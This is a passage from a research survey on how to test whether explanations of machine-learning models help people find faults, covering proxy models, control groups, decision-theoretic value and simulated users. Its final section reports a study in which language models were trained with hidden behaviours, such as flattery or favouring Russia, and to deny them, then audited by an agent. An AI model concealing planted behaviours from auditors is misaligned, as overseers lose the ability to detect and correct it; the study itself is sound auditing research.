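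A simpler design keeps the explanation and the controls apart. In *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (2024), experts view a dashboard that includes rules from a proxy, then use separate controls to change the training data. *EXMOS* (2024) studies the same approach and notes that researchers still know little about which explanations help people steer a model. With this design, users can't mistake an edited proxy for a repaired model, because they can't edit the proxy. But they have to work out for themselves which change to the data would remove a rule they dislike.

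### Replacing the model with the proxy

If the edited proxy is good enough, the hospital may not need the original model. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and any other explanation must be wrong about some cases.

The eleven-stump proxy for breast cancer supports this argument. It gave the same answers as the original model on the training data, so replacing the model would not have changed any of those predictions. In another DeforestVis example, an analyst wants to replace a diabetes model and chooses a proxy with eight stumps because doctors could understand it. That proxy agrees with the model only a little over 90% of the time, so almost one patient in ten might get a different prediction.

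In the hospital example, replacing the model with the edited proxy would change the labels of 140 patients, but only 40 of those changes come from deleting the tag rule. The other 100, which are easy to overlook, are cases where the proxy already disagreed with the model and nobody chose to make a change. Some may be improvements, but someone has to check them against the true outcomes, because agreement with the retired model no longer matters.

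Rudin's argument also gives no reason to prefer a proxy to other readable models. A proxy learns from the old model's outputs and may copy its faults, including ones the user hasn't found. The hospital should therefore train a tree of the same size on the true outcomes and compare it with the proxy. The tree trained on outcomes may be more accurate, as the control was in Eshbaugh's insurance example, though the proxy may do better when data are scarce.

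### Wrong about the model or wrong about the world

The case for a fixed proxy is that it works like a measuring instrument. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler model that researchers estimate from a limited number of observations of the original. On this view, a user's belief that the tag shouldn't matter is not an observation of the model, so it shouldn't affect the estimate. If it did, users with different beliefs would get different descriptions of the same model.

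The case for a responsive proxy is that users know things that are not in the data. For example, the bank's old records predate the change to its age limit, and the hospital's records don't identify the tag as administrative. Users can express this knowledge precisely by editing a rule, and one edited rule may help more than many corrected labels. When Daly and colleagues ran a test with little training data, rules that overrode the model improved accuracy more than new labels did.

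Users can be wrong, though. Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues watched 14 people write rules for the same three tasks. Most preferred rules that made sense to them, even though the guideline rules were more accurate. A system that accepts every edit would accept such mistakes too.

Much of the disagreement can be resolved by asking what the user thinks is wrong. A user might delete the same rule to say either that the model doesn't use the tag or that it shouldn't. The first is a claim about the model, which someone can test by changing the tag on some records. If the user is right, the proxy should change. The second is a claim about medicine or hospital administration. It is a reason to change the model, and the proxy should change only after the model does.

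An interface could ask users which of these they mean before accepting an edit. It could also use their tests to improve the proxy. If a user adds the tag to 50 records and saves the model's answers, training the proxy on these 50 new observations of the model makes it more accurate. This kind of feedback should satisfy both sides.

### Feedback and trust

People may stop giving feedback if nothing changes in response. Teso and colleagues list design principles for systems that learn from users' corrections, including always acting on feedback, showing its effects, making changes easy to undo and keeping explanations faithful to the model. They acknowledge that the principles conflict and that no general method satisfies all of them. For example, editing only the proxy shows the user an immediate effect but makes the explanation less faithful.

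Asking for feedback may also affect how people see a system. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust and Impressions of Model Accuracy* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes a study that used a simulated system for detecting objects in images. People who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, even if it improved in response.

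In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner and colleagues varied whether people saw explanations and whether they could give feedback. When the model was poor, people were frustrated if they saw explanations but couldn't give feedback. They also expected the model to correct itself, whether or not they had given feedback.

Lower trust may be the right reaction to a faulty model, since someone who has just corrected several errors has good reason to trust the system less. Neither result shows whether feedback helps people find faults. But if people expect a model to improve even when they have given it no feedback, they will probably expect it to improve after they delete a rule. A tool that edits only the proxy should make clear that the model hasn't changed.

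### Measuring the response

Existing studies only partly test how a system responds to feedback. Huang and colleagues measured whether the proxy improved, and Daly and colleagues measured overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues came closest to a full test, measuring both the intended change and the loss on the original data. None of the three planted a fault in a model, had people edit a proxy, and then checked whether the fault was gone from that same model.

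Such an experiment should answer four questions. The table gives invented results for a hospital that deletes the tag rule and retrains its model with counterexamples.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model take up the edit? | Add the tag to 50 untagged, low-risk records | No predictions change |
| Did the model change as intended? | Run the new model on the 40 tagged records | 12 become low-risk |
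| What else changed? | Compare the old and new models on the other 960 records | 25 predictions change |
| Do new proxies show the change? | Fit 20 new proxies to the new model | None uses the tag, and 17 use the ward |

The first result shows that the model no longer responds to the tag, but the model still rates 28 of the 40 tagged patients as high-risk. Judging by the new proxies, it has probably started using the ward, which the hospital can test by changing only the ward.

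Retraining a model often changes some predictions even when the data stay the same, so the hospital needs a baseline for the 25 other changes. It could get one by retraining the old model several times without the counterexamples. If about 15 of the 960 predictions change each time, the edit is probably responsible for only about 10 of the 25. The hospital should also compare the changed predictions with the true outcomes, since some of the changes may be corrections.

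The new proxies are useful evidence only if they agree closely with the new model. The software should also fit them without using the edited tree. Otherwise, the tag might be missing from them just because the user deleted it.

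## Separating what the explanation adds from what users already have

Suppose people see the hospital model's predictions along with a tree proxy, and 70% of them correctly blame the tag. The proxy may explain only part of that result. Some people could have noticed from the predictions alone that tagged patients always come out high-risk. A nurse might distrust an administrative tag as soon as she sees it in the records. Others may have looked harder just because they had a diagram to study.

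A study of fake hotel reviews shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers to tell genuine reviews from fake ones, with various kinds of help from a linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

| Help from the classifier | Correct answers |
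|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Its prediction | 61.9% |
| Its prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Its prediction and a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words | 72.5% |
| Its prediction and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap group did 21.4 points better than people who had no help, but the prediction alone accounts for about half of that gain. One sentence about the classifier's accuracy worked at least as well as the heatmap.

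*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes the same problem. Predictions generally improved people's decisions, but the evidence that explanations helped further was inconclusive. The researchers note that without a predictions-only group, they would have wrongly credited the explanations with the improvement.

Explanations can also fail to help professionals. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts judged real online purchases. The analysts did no better with LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter than with the model's score alone.

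### Six control conditions

An experimenter can isolate what the proxy adds by comparing people who see it with several other groups. The table shows what each group would get in the hospital example.

| Condition | What people get | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation or predictions | The patient records | What people guess from knowing the task |
| Predictions only | Records and the model's predictions | What people can work out from the predictions |
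| Placebo | The same, plus an uninformative tree that looks like the proxy | The effect of having something to study |
| Label-trained control | The same, plus a tree of the proxy's size trained on true outcomes | What a readable model teaches people about the task |
| Proxy of a different model | The same, plus a tree trained on another model's outputs | The effect of anything that proxies have in common |
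| Full disclosure | The same, plus a plain description of the fault | How well people do when they know the answer |

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from psychology. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even if the reason contained no information. The survey found that most studies of AI explanations used a group with no explanation as the baseline, and it cites a proposal to use a placebo explanation instead.

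Shymanski, Brue and Sen go further in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), where they expect almost any explanation that isn't obviously false to satisfy users more than no explanation would. For *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), they taught people when to start claiming US Social Security, using placebo explanations, useful ones or none. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that users found placebo and useful explanations equally satisfying.

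Lukassen and colleagues made their own placebos by swapping explanations between cases. A language model wrote short texts explaining forecasts of a household's electricity use, and other runs of language models, standing in for people, judged how large each forecast's error was. Accuracy was 45.0% without a text, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with a text about a different week. Both kinds of text raised confidence. But accuracy with the real text was only 39.2% in an earlier experiment in the paper with the same task and information, so the placebo experiment can't reliably detect a difference of two points between real texts and placebos.

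A text about a different week may still contain true statements about the model, for instance that it relies mostly on the previous week's consumption. Swapping texts therefore removes information about the particular case but can leave information about the model.

A placebo is harder to make for a global proxy. An experimenter could keep the shape of the tree and fill it with questions about randomly chosen features, but people might recognise it as nonsense or notice that it contradicts the predictions. It could also lead them to blame the wrong feature. The proxy group might then do better than the placebo group only because the placebo misled people, even if the proxy didn't help. Including a group that sees only the predictions would reveal this. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends a baseline without explanations and, in comparative studies,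 also one with other explanations, such as random ones.

### Subtracting what people learn about the task

Suppose the experimenter gets these results:

| What people saw | Found the fault |
|---|---|
| Predictions only | 50% |
| Predictions and a label-trained control | 58% |
| Predictions and the true proxy | 70% |

The proxy's uplift is 20 points. A control tree trained without any of the model's outputs produces an uplift of 8 points, so only the other 12 depend on information about this model. The control's success is unsurprising because models that learn the same task can resemble each other closely, as the medical-coding network HAN and its own control did.

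Information about the task can be more useful than information about the model. Chen and Talwalkar describe a second experiment, in which people matched documents as a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Standard explanations made people more confident but significantly less accurate than the model's score alone did. A tool that highlighted similar passages in the documents, without explaining the model, improved their choices.

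The label-trained control can also expose the fault when the fault comes from the data. If the tag predicts the outcome in the training records, a tree trained on those outcomes may also split on the tag. People who read the tree would find the fault, and the experimenter would subtract their success as if it came from ordinary knowledge of the task. The 12 points would then understate how much the proxy reveals about the model. To avoid this, the experimenter could train the control on records in which the tag is equally common in both outcome groups, or plant the fault in the model itself, for instance by changing its output whenever a record has the tag.

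Measuring what the explanation adds also takes many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 58% and 70%, an experimenter would need about 250 people in each group. Arora's hotel-review study had about 25 per group. With 50 per group, the margin of error on that 12-point difference would be about 19 points.

Showing some people a proxy of a different model is a stricter comparison because they still see a real proxy made by the same method. In the hospital study, this could be a proxy of a clean model. If people who see it blame the tag as often as people who see the true proxy, then the true proxy's tag rule isn't what helped the people who saw it.

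### Telling people the answer

Full disclosure shows how much room for improvement there was, as EvalXRL's planned "cheat oracle" is meant to do for repairs.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried something close to full disclosure with people who had machine-learning experience. They compared two image classifiers that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had learned from mislabelled photos and actually detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants said which classifier they would use in various situations and which they thought was more likely to be right about particular photos.

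Some participants saw artificial "oracle" heatmaps, which followed simple rules and nearly gave away the answer. Those who had these heatmaps throughout chose correctly 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for people without explanations. The difference was not statistically significant. However, judging by the margins of error, each group had only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit.

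The written answers suggest that the oracle helped people notice the fault. Of the people who saw the oracle, 41.7% mentioned the faulty classifier's false detections of cars or other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations (probably one person out of six). Participants interpreted the oracle's simple rules in widely different ways. In a debugging study, a plain sentence such as "the model labels every tagged patient high-risk" would be a better form of full disclosure than a heatmap.

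### An explanation as information for a decision

Control groups measure what people gain, but they don't show how much an explanation could have offered. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to work this out. They treat each use of an explanation as a decision problem with these parts:

- The **state**, s, is the fact the user doesn't know, such as whether a patient has a disease. Each possible state has a prior probability.
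- The **action**, a, is what the user chooses, such as whether to do a biopsy.
- The **utility**, u(a, s), is the score for taking action a when the state is s.
- The **signal**, V, is what the user sees before choosing. It can include the features of the case (X), the model's prediction and the explanation (Z).

An ideal user knows how often each signal occurs with each state, updates the probabilities accordingly and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The ideal user's average score is

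R(V) = average over signals of (highest expected utility of any action, given the signal)

Without a signal, the ideal user must choose the same action every time:

R(none) = highest expected utility of any single action

The value of the information is R(V) − R(none).

In the paper's medical example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping the biopsy scores 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Doing a biopsy on everyone would average 0.4, so the ideal user without a signal skips every biopsy and scores 0.5. Suppose a scan then divides the patients into two equal groups, with disease rates of 70% and 10%. The ideal user does biopsies only on the first group and averages (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6, so the scan is worth 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1.

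Guo and colleagues define three values for an explanation. In the table, A stands for the decisions people make without it.

| Value | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(none) | What an ideal user could gain from the features of each case |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | How much of that information is missing from people's own decisions |
| Behavioural | average score with the explanation − average score without it | What real people gain |

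The theoretic value depends on the problem and is the same for every explanation. If it is small, explanations have little point because knowing the details of a case hardly improves the decision. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate how much an ideal user could gain from each explanation alone, R(Z) − R(none).

R(A) is the score of an ideal user who sees only people's decisions. If doctors were wrong about every patient, an ideal user could reverse their decisions and get a perfect score. R(A) therefore measures the information in people's decisions, and there may be more of it than their accuracy suggests. Researchers can estimate R(A) by collecting decisions from a small sample of people before testing any explanations.

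The behavioural value is the same as uplift, and researchers should measure it by randomly assigning people to see the explanation or not. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only the base rates. Guo and colleagues treat the second case as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people the base rates might have helped just as much.

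Guo and colleagues used real hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate the theoretic value of the biopsy decision at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without a signal. LIME and SHAP explanations provided only a small part of this value on their own, and examples of similar patients provided somewhat more. Most of the useful information was in the records and X-rays.

### Why an ideal user would gain nothing

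The framework leads to a surprising result. If an ideal user already has the features and the prediction, adding the explanation doesn't improve the expected score:

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

Software computes the explanation from the features and the prediction, so someone who has both could in principle compute it too. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell states that if you can produce one signal from another without knowing the state, the first can't lead to better decisions than the second. Adding the explanation therefore can't improve an ideal user's decisions. It can't worsen them either, because the user can ignore it, so the two scores are equal. The same argument shows that the prediction adds nothing if the user already has every feature the model used.

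Real people aren't ideal users, and Guo and colleagues suggest two ways an explanation might help them. People may not be able to extract all the relevant information from an X-ray or a long text, and an explanation can give them some of it in an easier form. Or they may know the probabilities but choose badly, and an explanation can help them judge whether the model's prediction is right. In both cases, the explanation helps by making existing information easier to use.

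### When the unknown is the model

This result doesn't carry over directly to debugging. It assumes that the explanation depends only on the features and prediction the user sees, which is reasonable when the state is a patient's disease and the model is fixed. Someone debugging the hospital model wants to know whether it relies on the tag. A faulty model and a clean one could give the same predictions for the patients shown but have very different proxies.

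Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model relies on the tag, and the user sees predictions for 20 untagged patients that would be the same either way. An ideal user can only guess whether the model relies on the tag, and will be right half the time. Suppose the user then also sees a proxy trained on the model's outputs for 1,000 patients, 40 of them tagged. If the tag appears in the proxies of 90% of models that rely on it and 10% of models that don't, the ideal user will be right 90% of the time. The proxy raises the user's accuracy by 0.4, even though the user already had the features and the predictions.

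The extra information comes from predictions the user never saw. An ideal user who had all 1,000 records with the model's outputs would gain nothing from the proxy, because they could compute it from that table. The proxy therefore helps a real person by summarising the results of many queries and making them easier to understand.

Experimenters can separate the two by adding a group that gets the full table of predictions and tools to sort and filter it. If that group finds the tag as often as the proxy group does, the proxy helped only by giving people access to more predictions. This would be a fair baseline for most debugging, since developers can usually run their model as often as they like.

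Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, prove that explanations can reduce the number of queries needed to audit an unknown model. Their auditor checks whether changing one feature ever changes the model's prediction. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of pairs get different predictions, the auditor must test about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one that does.

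Now suppose the auditor knows the model is linear. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that would get a different prediction. In a linear model, the shortest way to change the prediction is to change every feature in proportion to its weight. If the counterfactual leaves the tag unchanged, the tag's weight must be zero, so the auditor can tell from a single query whether the model uses the tag.

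Other explanations save fewer queries. An anchor is a region around an input in which the model gives the same prediction. In the worst case, anchors add no information beyond the predictions, though in experiments typical anchors reduced the number of queries considerably. For decision trees, showing the path to each prediction lets the auditor finish within a number of queries proportional to the size of the tree.

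These savings depend on the explanations being accurate, which can be hard to check. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) shows that when inputs have many features, outsiders who can collect only predictions and local explanations may need an enormous number of queries to detect explanations that don't match the model. A developer has less reason to fear deliberate deception, but an unfaithful proxy could be just as misleading.

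In Guo and colleagues' debugging example, the state is the true labels of new cases, the action is the repaired model, and the utility is that model's accuracy. An ideal user would ignore the old model and build the best possible classifier from the data, so the example describes how to score a repair but not how to find a fault. In their auditing example, which is closer to fault-finding, the state is a model trained on biased data, the action is to name the bias, and the user scores 1 for naming it correctly.

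### Heatmaps of random words

Lai and Tan had also tested a placebo, showing one group the classifier's predictions with ten randomly highlighted words. Guo and colleagues reanalysed this study and a second one, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The table shows how much each explanation added to people's accuracy.

| Task | Explanation | Gain in accuracy (95% interval) |
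|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heatmap | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 |

All three explanations reliably improved people's detection of fake reviews, as Guo and colleagues conclude, but the random heatmap achieved about 70% of the real heatmap's gain. The information in the highlighted words accounts for only the remaining 0.03, and the intervals overlap so much that this difference could be chance.

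Random highlights probably helped by persuading people to follow a classifier that was usually right. People followed its prediction 73.4% of the time with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. Lai and Tan found this difference statistically significant, so which words were highlighted did affect people somewhat. But someone who followed the classifier on a random 78.7% of reviews would be right about 71% of the time, almost as often as the people who saw the real heatmap.

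To debug a model, people need to be able to tell when it is wrong. People with the real heatmap followed correct predictions somewhat more often than incorrect ones, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. If the classifier had usually been wrong, the same increase in trust would have lowered their accuracy.

The framework makes the sentiment results less surprising. People could already judge the reviews fairly well, and the explanations contained almost no useful information that their own decisions lacked. The one exception was an explanation of the model's preferred answer for book reviews. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted the weak results before recruiting anyone to test the explanations.

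### An audit with simulated judges

Guo and colleagues also tried their framework on a task that involved identifying a model. They trained one small language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. For each test prompt, they randomly picked one of the two to continue the text, and a judge had to decide whether it was the model trained on toxic comments.

The explanation listed features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns. Qwen3-14B, an open language model, described each feature in words and acted as the judge. Listing one or two features didn't improve the judge's accuracy, but three improved it by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05). By the framework's estimate, an ideal user could get nearly all the available information from three features, so the judge left most of it unused.

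The experiment lacked a placebo, such as descriptions of randomly chosen features, so the improvement from three features to five might come from the longer text. The judge was a language model, so its gains may not match what people would achieve.

The claim that predictions add nothing once the user has the inputs can't hold in the audit, where the model is the unknown. The prompts were assigned at random, so a prompt alone gives no information about which model continued it. The useful information must come from the continuation or the model's internal activity.

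The estimates wouldn't have exposed this problem. Guo and colleagues group similar inputs to avoid overfitting, but only within sets of cases that share the same prediction and a similar explanation. The estimated value of the inputs therefore includes information from the explanation, whether or not the inputs contain it.

### What a meta-analysis can and can't isolate

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), as evidence that explanations don't significantly improve decisions. They describe it as covering 370 studies, about half of which provided an explanation. But it covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, and the 370 are effect sizes. Of these, 142 (38%) come from conditions with an explanation.

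People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.62 standard deviations when they had an explanation and by 0.65 when they didn't. The difference between the two wasn't significant, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give explanations less attention. That suggestion goes further than the evidence allows, because the conditions with and without explanations came largely from different experiments. Those experiments had different tasks and participants, which could hide a benefit of explanations.

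*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer analysis by the same team, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Unlike the earlier analysis, it found a larger gain over people alone when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this result exploratory because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and because studies with explanations may differ in other ways.

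Both analyses measure these gains against people working without AI, so each gain includes the benefit of the AI's answers. Neither separates the effect of an explanation's content from a placebo effect. Most of the effects in the older analysis also come from tasks such as classifying an image or judging a text, and people's success at those tasks is weak evidence that they can find faults in a model.

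### Varying agreement and content separately

A better experiment would vary a proxy's agreement with the model independently of whether the proxy reveals the fault. Lakkaraju and Bastani did part of this by keeping agreement between 97% and 99% while changing which features their proxies mentioned. The full experiment could be run in the hospital example with four proxies, tested on 1,000 patients.

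| Proxy | Tagged patients matched | Other patients matched | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement, tag rule | 40 of 40 | 920 of 960 | 96% |
| High agreement, no tag rule | 0 of 40 | 960 of 960 | 96% |
| Low agreement, tag rule | 40 of 40 | 760 of 960 | 80% |
| Low agreement, no tag rule | 0 of 40 | 800 of 960 | 80% |

The trees should all have the same number of questions. The experimenter could lower agreement by changing thresholds in rules unrelated to the tag. Each participant in the proxy groups would see one proxy and the model's predictions, then name the cause of the errors. Other groups would get predictions only, a label-trained control, or full disclosure. Another group would see a clean model with its own proxy, to measure false alarms.

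| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The tag rule helps and agreement doesn't | Agreement is a poor way to choose a proxy for finding this fault |
| Agreement helps and the tag rule doesn't | People find the fault in some way other than reading the rule |
| Both help, separately | A proxy needs to reveal the fault, and closer imitation is also worth having |
| The tag rule helps only when agreement is high | People may dismiss the rule after seeing the proxy contradict the model elsewhere |
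| Neither helps, but full disclosure does | People can do the task but can't get the answer from these proxies |
| Even full disclosure doesn't help | The task or the instructions are the obstacle |

The fourth result would need the most participants to establish. Detecting a 12-point difference between the tag rule's effects at high and low agreement takes about four times as many people as detecting a 12-point overall effect, or roughly 2,000 instead of 500.

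The second result is possible because a proxy without the tag rule could still lead people to the tag. The high-agreement version disagrees with the model on 40 patients, all of whom have the tag. Anyone who lists the disagreements would see the pattern immediately. In the low-agreement version's list, the same 40 patients are mixed in with 160 others. The experimenter could test whether this accounts for the result by giving only half the participants in each group a list of the cases on which the proxy and the model disagree.

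## Using simulated users and AI agents in place of people

The experiment with four proxies could need as many as 2,000 participants, which few research groups can afford. Chen, Plumb and colleagues add in *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation* (2021) that studies with people are slow and hard to control, so the results are often noisy. Participants who have found the tag also can't search for it again with a different explanation, because they already know the answer.

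Software can start each test with no memory of earlier ones. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent try to improve another, and the first agent tested 78 versions in about 25 hours for roughly $600. EvalXRL's planned coder and the judges in Guo and colleagues' audit are also language models. Using programs saves time and money, but their results only help in choosing a proxy for people to use if people would have done something similar.

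### Training a program to answer the user's question

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call their method SimEvals. The simulated user is an ordinary classifier, and it doesn't imitate how people think. For the hospital model, the method would work like this:

1. Define the use case as a question with a known answer, such as "Did this model learn to rely on the tag?"
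2. Train many models, half of them with the planted fault. For each one, record what a participant would see, such as 1,000 patients with the model's predictions and explanations.
3. Train the classifier to answer the question from these records, using some of the models.
4. Test it on the other models. Its accuracy measures how much usable information the explanations contain.

The experimenters repeat this for each explanation method and for a baseline without explanations. The Explainer Divergence Score works similarly, but SimEvals can handle any question with a known answer.

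Chen and colleagues tried three use cases. In the first, the user predicts the model's output for a case. In the second, the user says whether the output would rise if one feature increased. In the third, the user says whether a model learned from data with a bug that replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38.

The table compares the program's accuracy with people's. The human figures for predicting outputs come from Hase and Bansal's 2020 study. For each of the other tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 crowdworkers, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

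| Task | Explanation | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the output | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Would the output rise? | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Would the output rise? | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Would the output rise? | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Find the data bug | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
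| Find the data bug | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Find the data bug | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Find the data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

The large differences in the program's accuracy also appeared in people's. For both, LIME was far ahead on the second task, and SHAP and GAM were far ahead on the third. The smaller differences didn't carry over, as when SHAP improved the program's accuracy on the second task by 4.6 points but people did slightly worse with it than with no explanation. With SHAP, the program found every data bug, while people found about two-thirds. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to act only on statistically significant gaps and not to treat the program's accuracy as a forecast of people's.

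This is good evidence for using the program as a quick screening test, though it rests on only eight explanation conditions. The program also succeeded partly because LIME fits a slope around the case, and the sign of that slope is almost enough to answer the second question. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features, so a positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. On the first task, the program saw the LIME explanation of the case it had to predict, and the weights probably revealed the answer.

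For debugging, SimEvals has the same main limitation as the Explainer Divergence Score. The program and the crowdworkers both practised on labelled examples of the bug, so their results can't show whether an explanation would lead a developer to suspect a fault nobody had mentioned.

SimEvals can still help researchers design a study with people. The program detected the data bug 63.2% of the time with SHAP explanations of one record, 84% with 10 records and 99.8% with 100. Chen and colleagues therefore showed people scatter plots summarising 1,000 records. If a well-trained program had failed even with 1,000, recruiting people would probably have been a waste of money. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied SimEvals to an experiment with fraud analysts and repeated the warning that the scores measure predictive information, not how a user decides.

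### A language model as the reader

A language model can read an explanation in words and needs far fewer examples. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to test whether explanations help a reader predict the answers of two smaller language models. They planted no flaws in these models, which answered yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and harmful requests. GPT-4 had to predict the probability of a "yes".

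For each test question, GPT-4 received ten similar questions with the model's answers. In the explanation conditions, it also received explanations of those ten answers, but not of the test answer, since that explanation could have leaked the answer. The test questions included phrases missing from the examples. The team avoided questions with an objectively right answer. If the questions had been about calculus, an explanation that only taught calculus would have helped GPT-4 predict any competent model's answers.

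If the model's probability of "yes" is y and GPT-4 predicts p, the error is

error = y ln(y / p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y) / (1 − p))

The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 0.09 for predicting 60% when the truth is 80%. Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. None of the four kinds of explanation reliably reduced the error, with averages of 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second.

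GPT-4 can use a good explanation. Mills and colleagues tested this by replacing the language model being explained with a simple formula and writing good explanations of it by hand. A rough description in words cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the formula's actual weights cut it to 0.16. But the handwritten explanations described the whole formula, while the four methods each explained one answer at a time. Arora's participants also learned more from a list that applied to every review than from highlights on single reviews.

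### Random rules planted in small models

Zhong and colleagues trained each of 720 small language models to follow a known rule. Each rule was a random decision tree that used one to four of ten fields to make a decision, such as whether to buy a car. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest learned only to answer.

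The agent received ten cases with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those cases. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the other 90 cases. The table shows how often the predictions matched the model's answers, with 90% margins of about two points either way.

| What the agent received besides ten cases | No explanation training | Truthful models | Misleading models |
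|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each field, and RelP, a refinement of the same idea, beat the no-tool baseline in all three groups. The logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activity into words, gave no reliable improvement. When a model had learned to explain itself truthfully, asking it worked better than any of the tools.

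The paper also tests a plain search program with no tool, which listed decision trees consistent with the ten cases and took a majority vote. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, about as good as the language-model agent with gradients. The program had an advantage because the fact that the rule was a tree was built into it, but the comparison shows that the baseline agent left information in the ten cases unused. Some of the uplift from gradients may therefore make up for the agent's weak search, and a better agent might gain less.

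The evidence for RelP is stronger when the task is to name the fields in the rule. On models with no explanation training, the agent's F1 was 78.4% with RelP and 61.6% without a tool, while the search program's was 68.0%. For the most complicated rules, RelP raised the agent's F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% but its accuracy at predicting answers only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Scoring only predictions would have missed most of RelP's help with diagnosis.

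Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. In one scenario, after controlling for a field's identity and value, whether the field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The field's identity explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, so they mostly reflected which field the model was reading, which anyone could see from the input.

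### Good tools that don't help the agent

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open-ended task. They trained 56 versions of a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After its investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, and every model had a planted behaviour, so the results include hit rates but no false-alarm rates.

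The agent's success depended more on how a tool was packaged than on which technique the tool used. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three techniques for drawing out unusual responses made no difference when the agent had to operate them itself (34.5% to 35.0%). When a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the same techniques and returned all the results, the success rates rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

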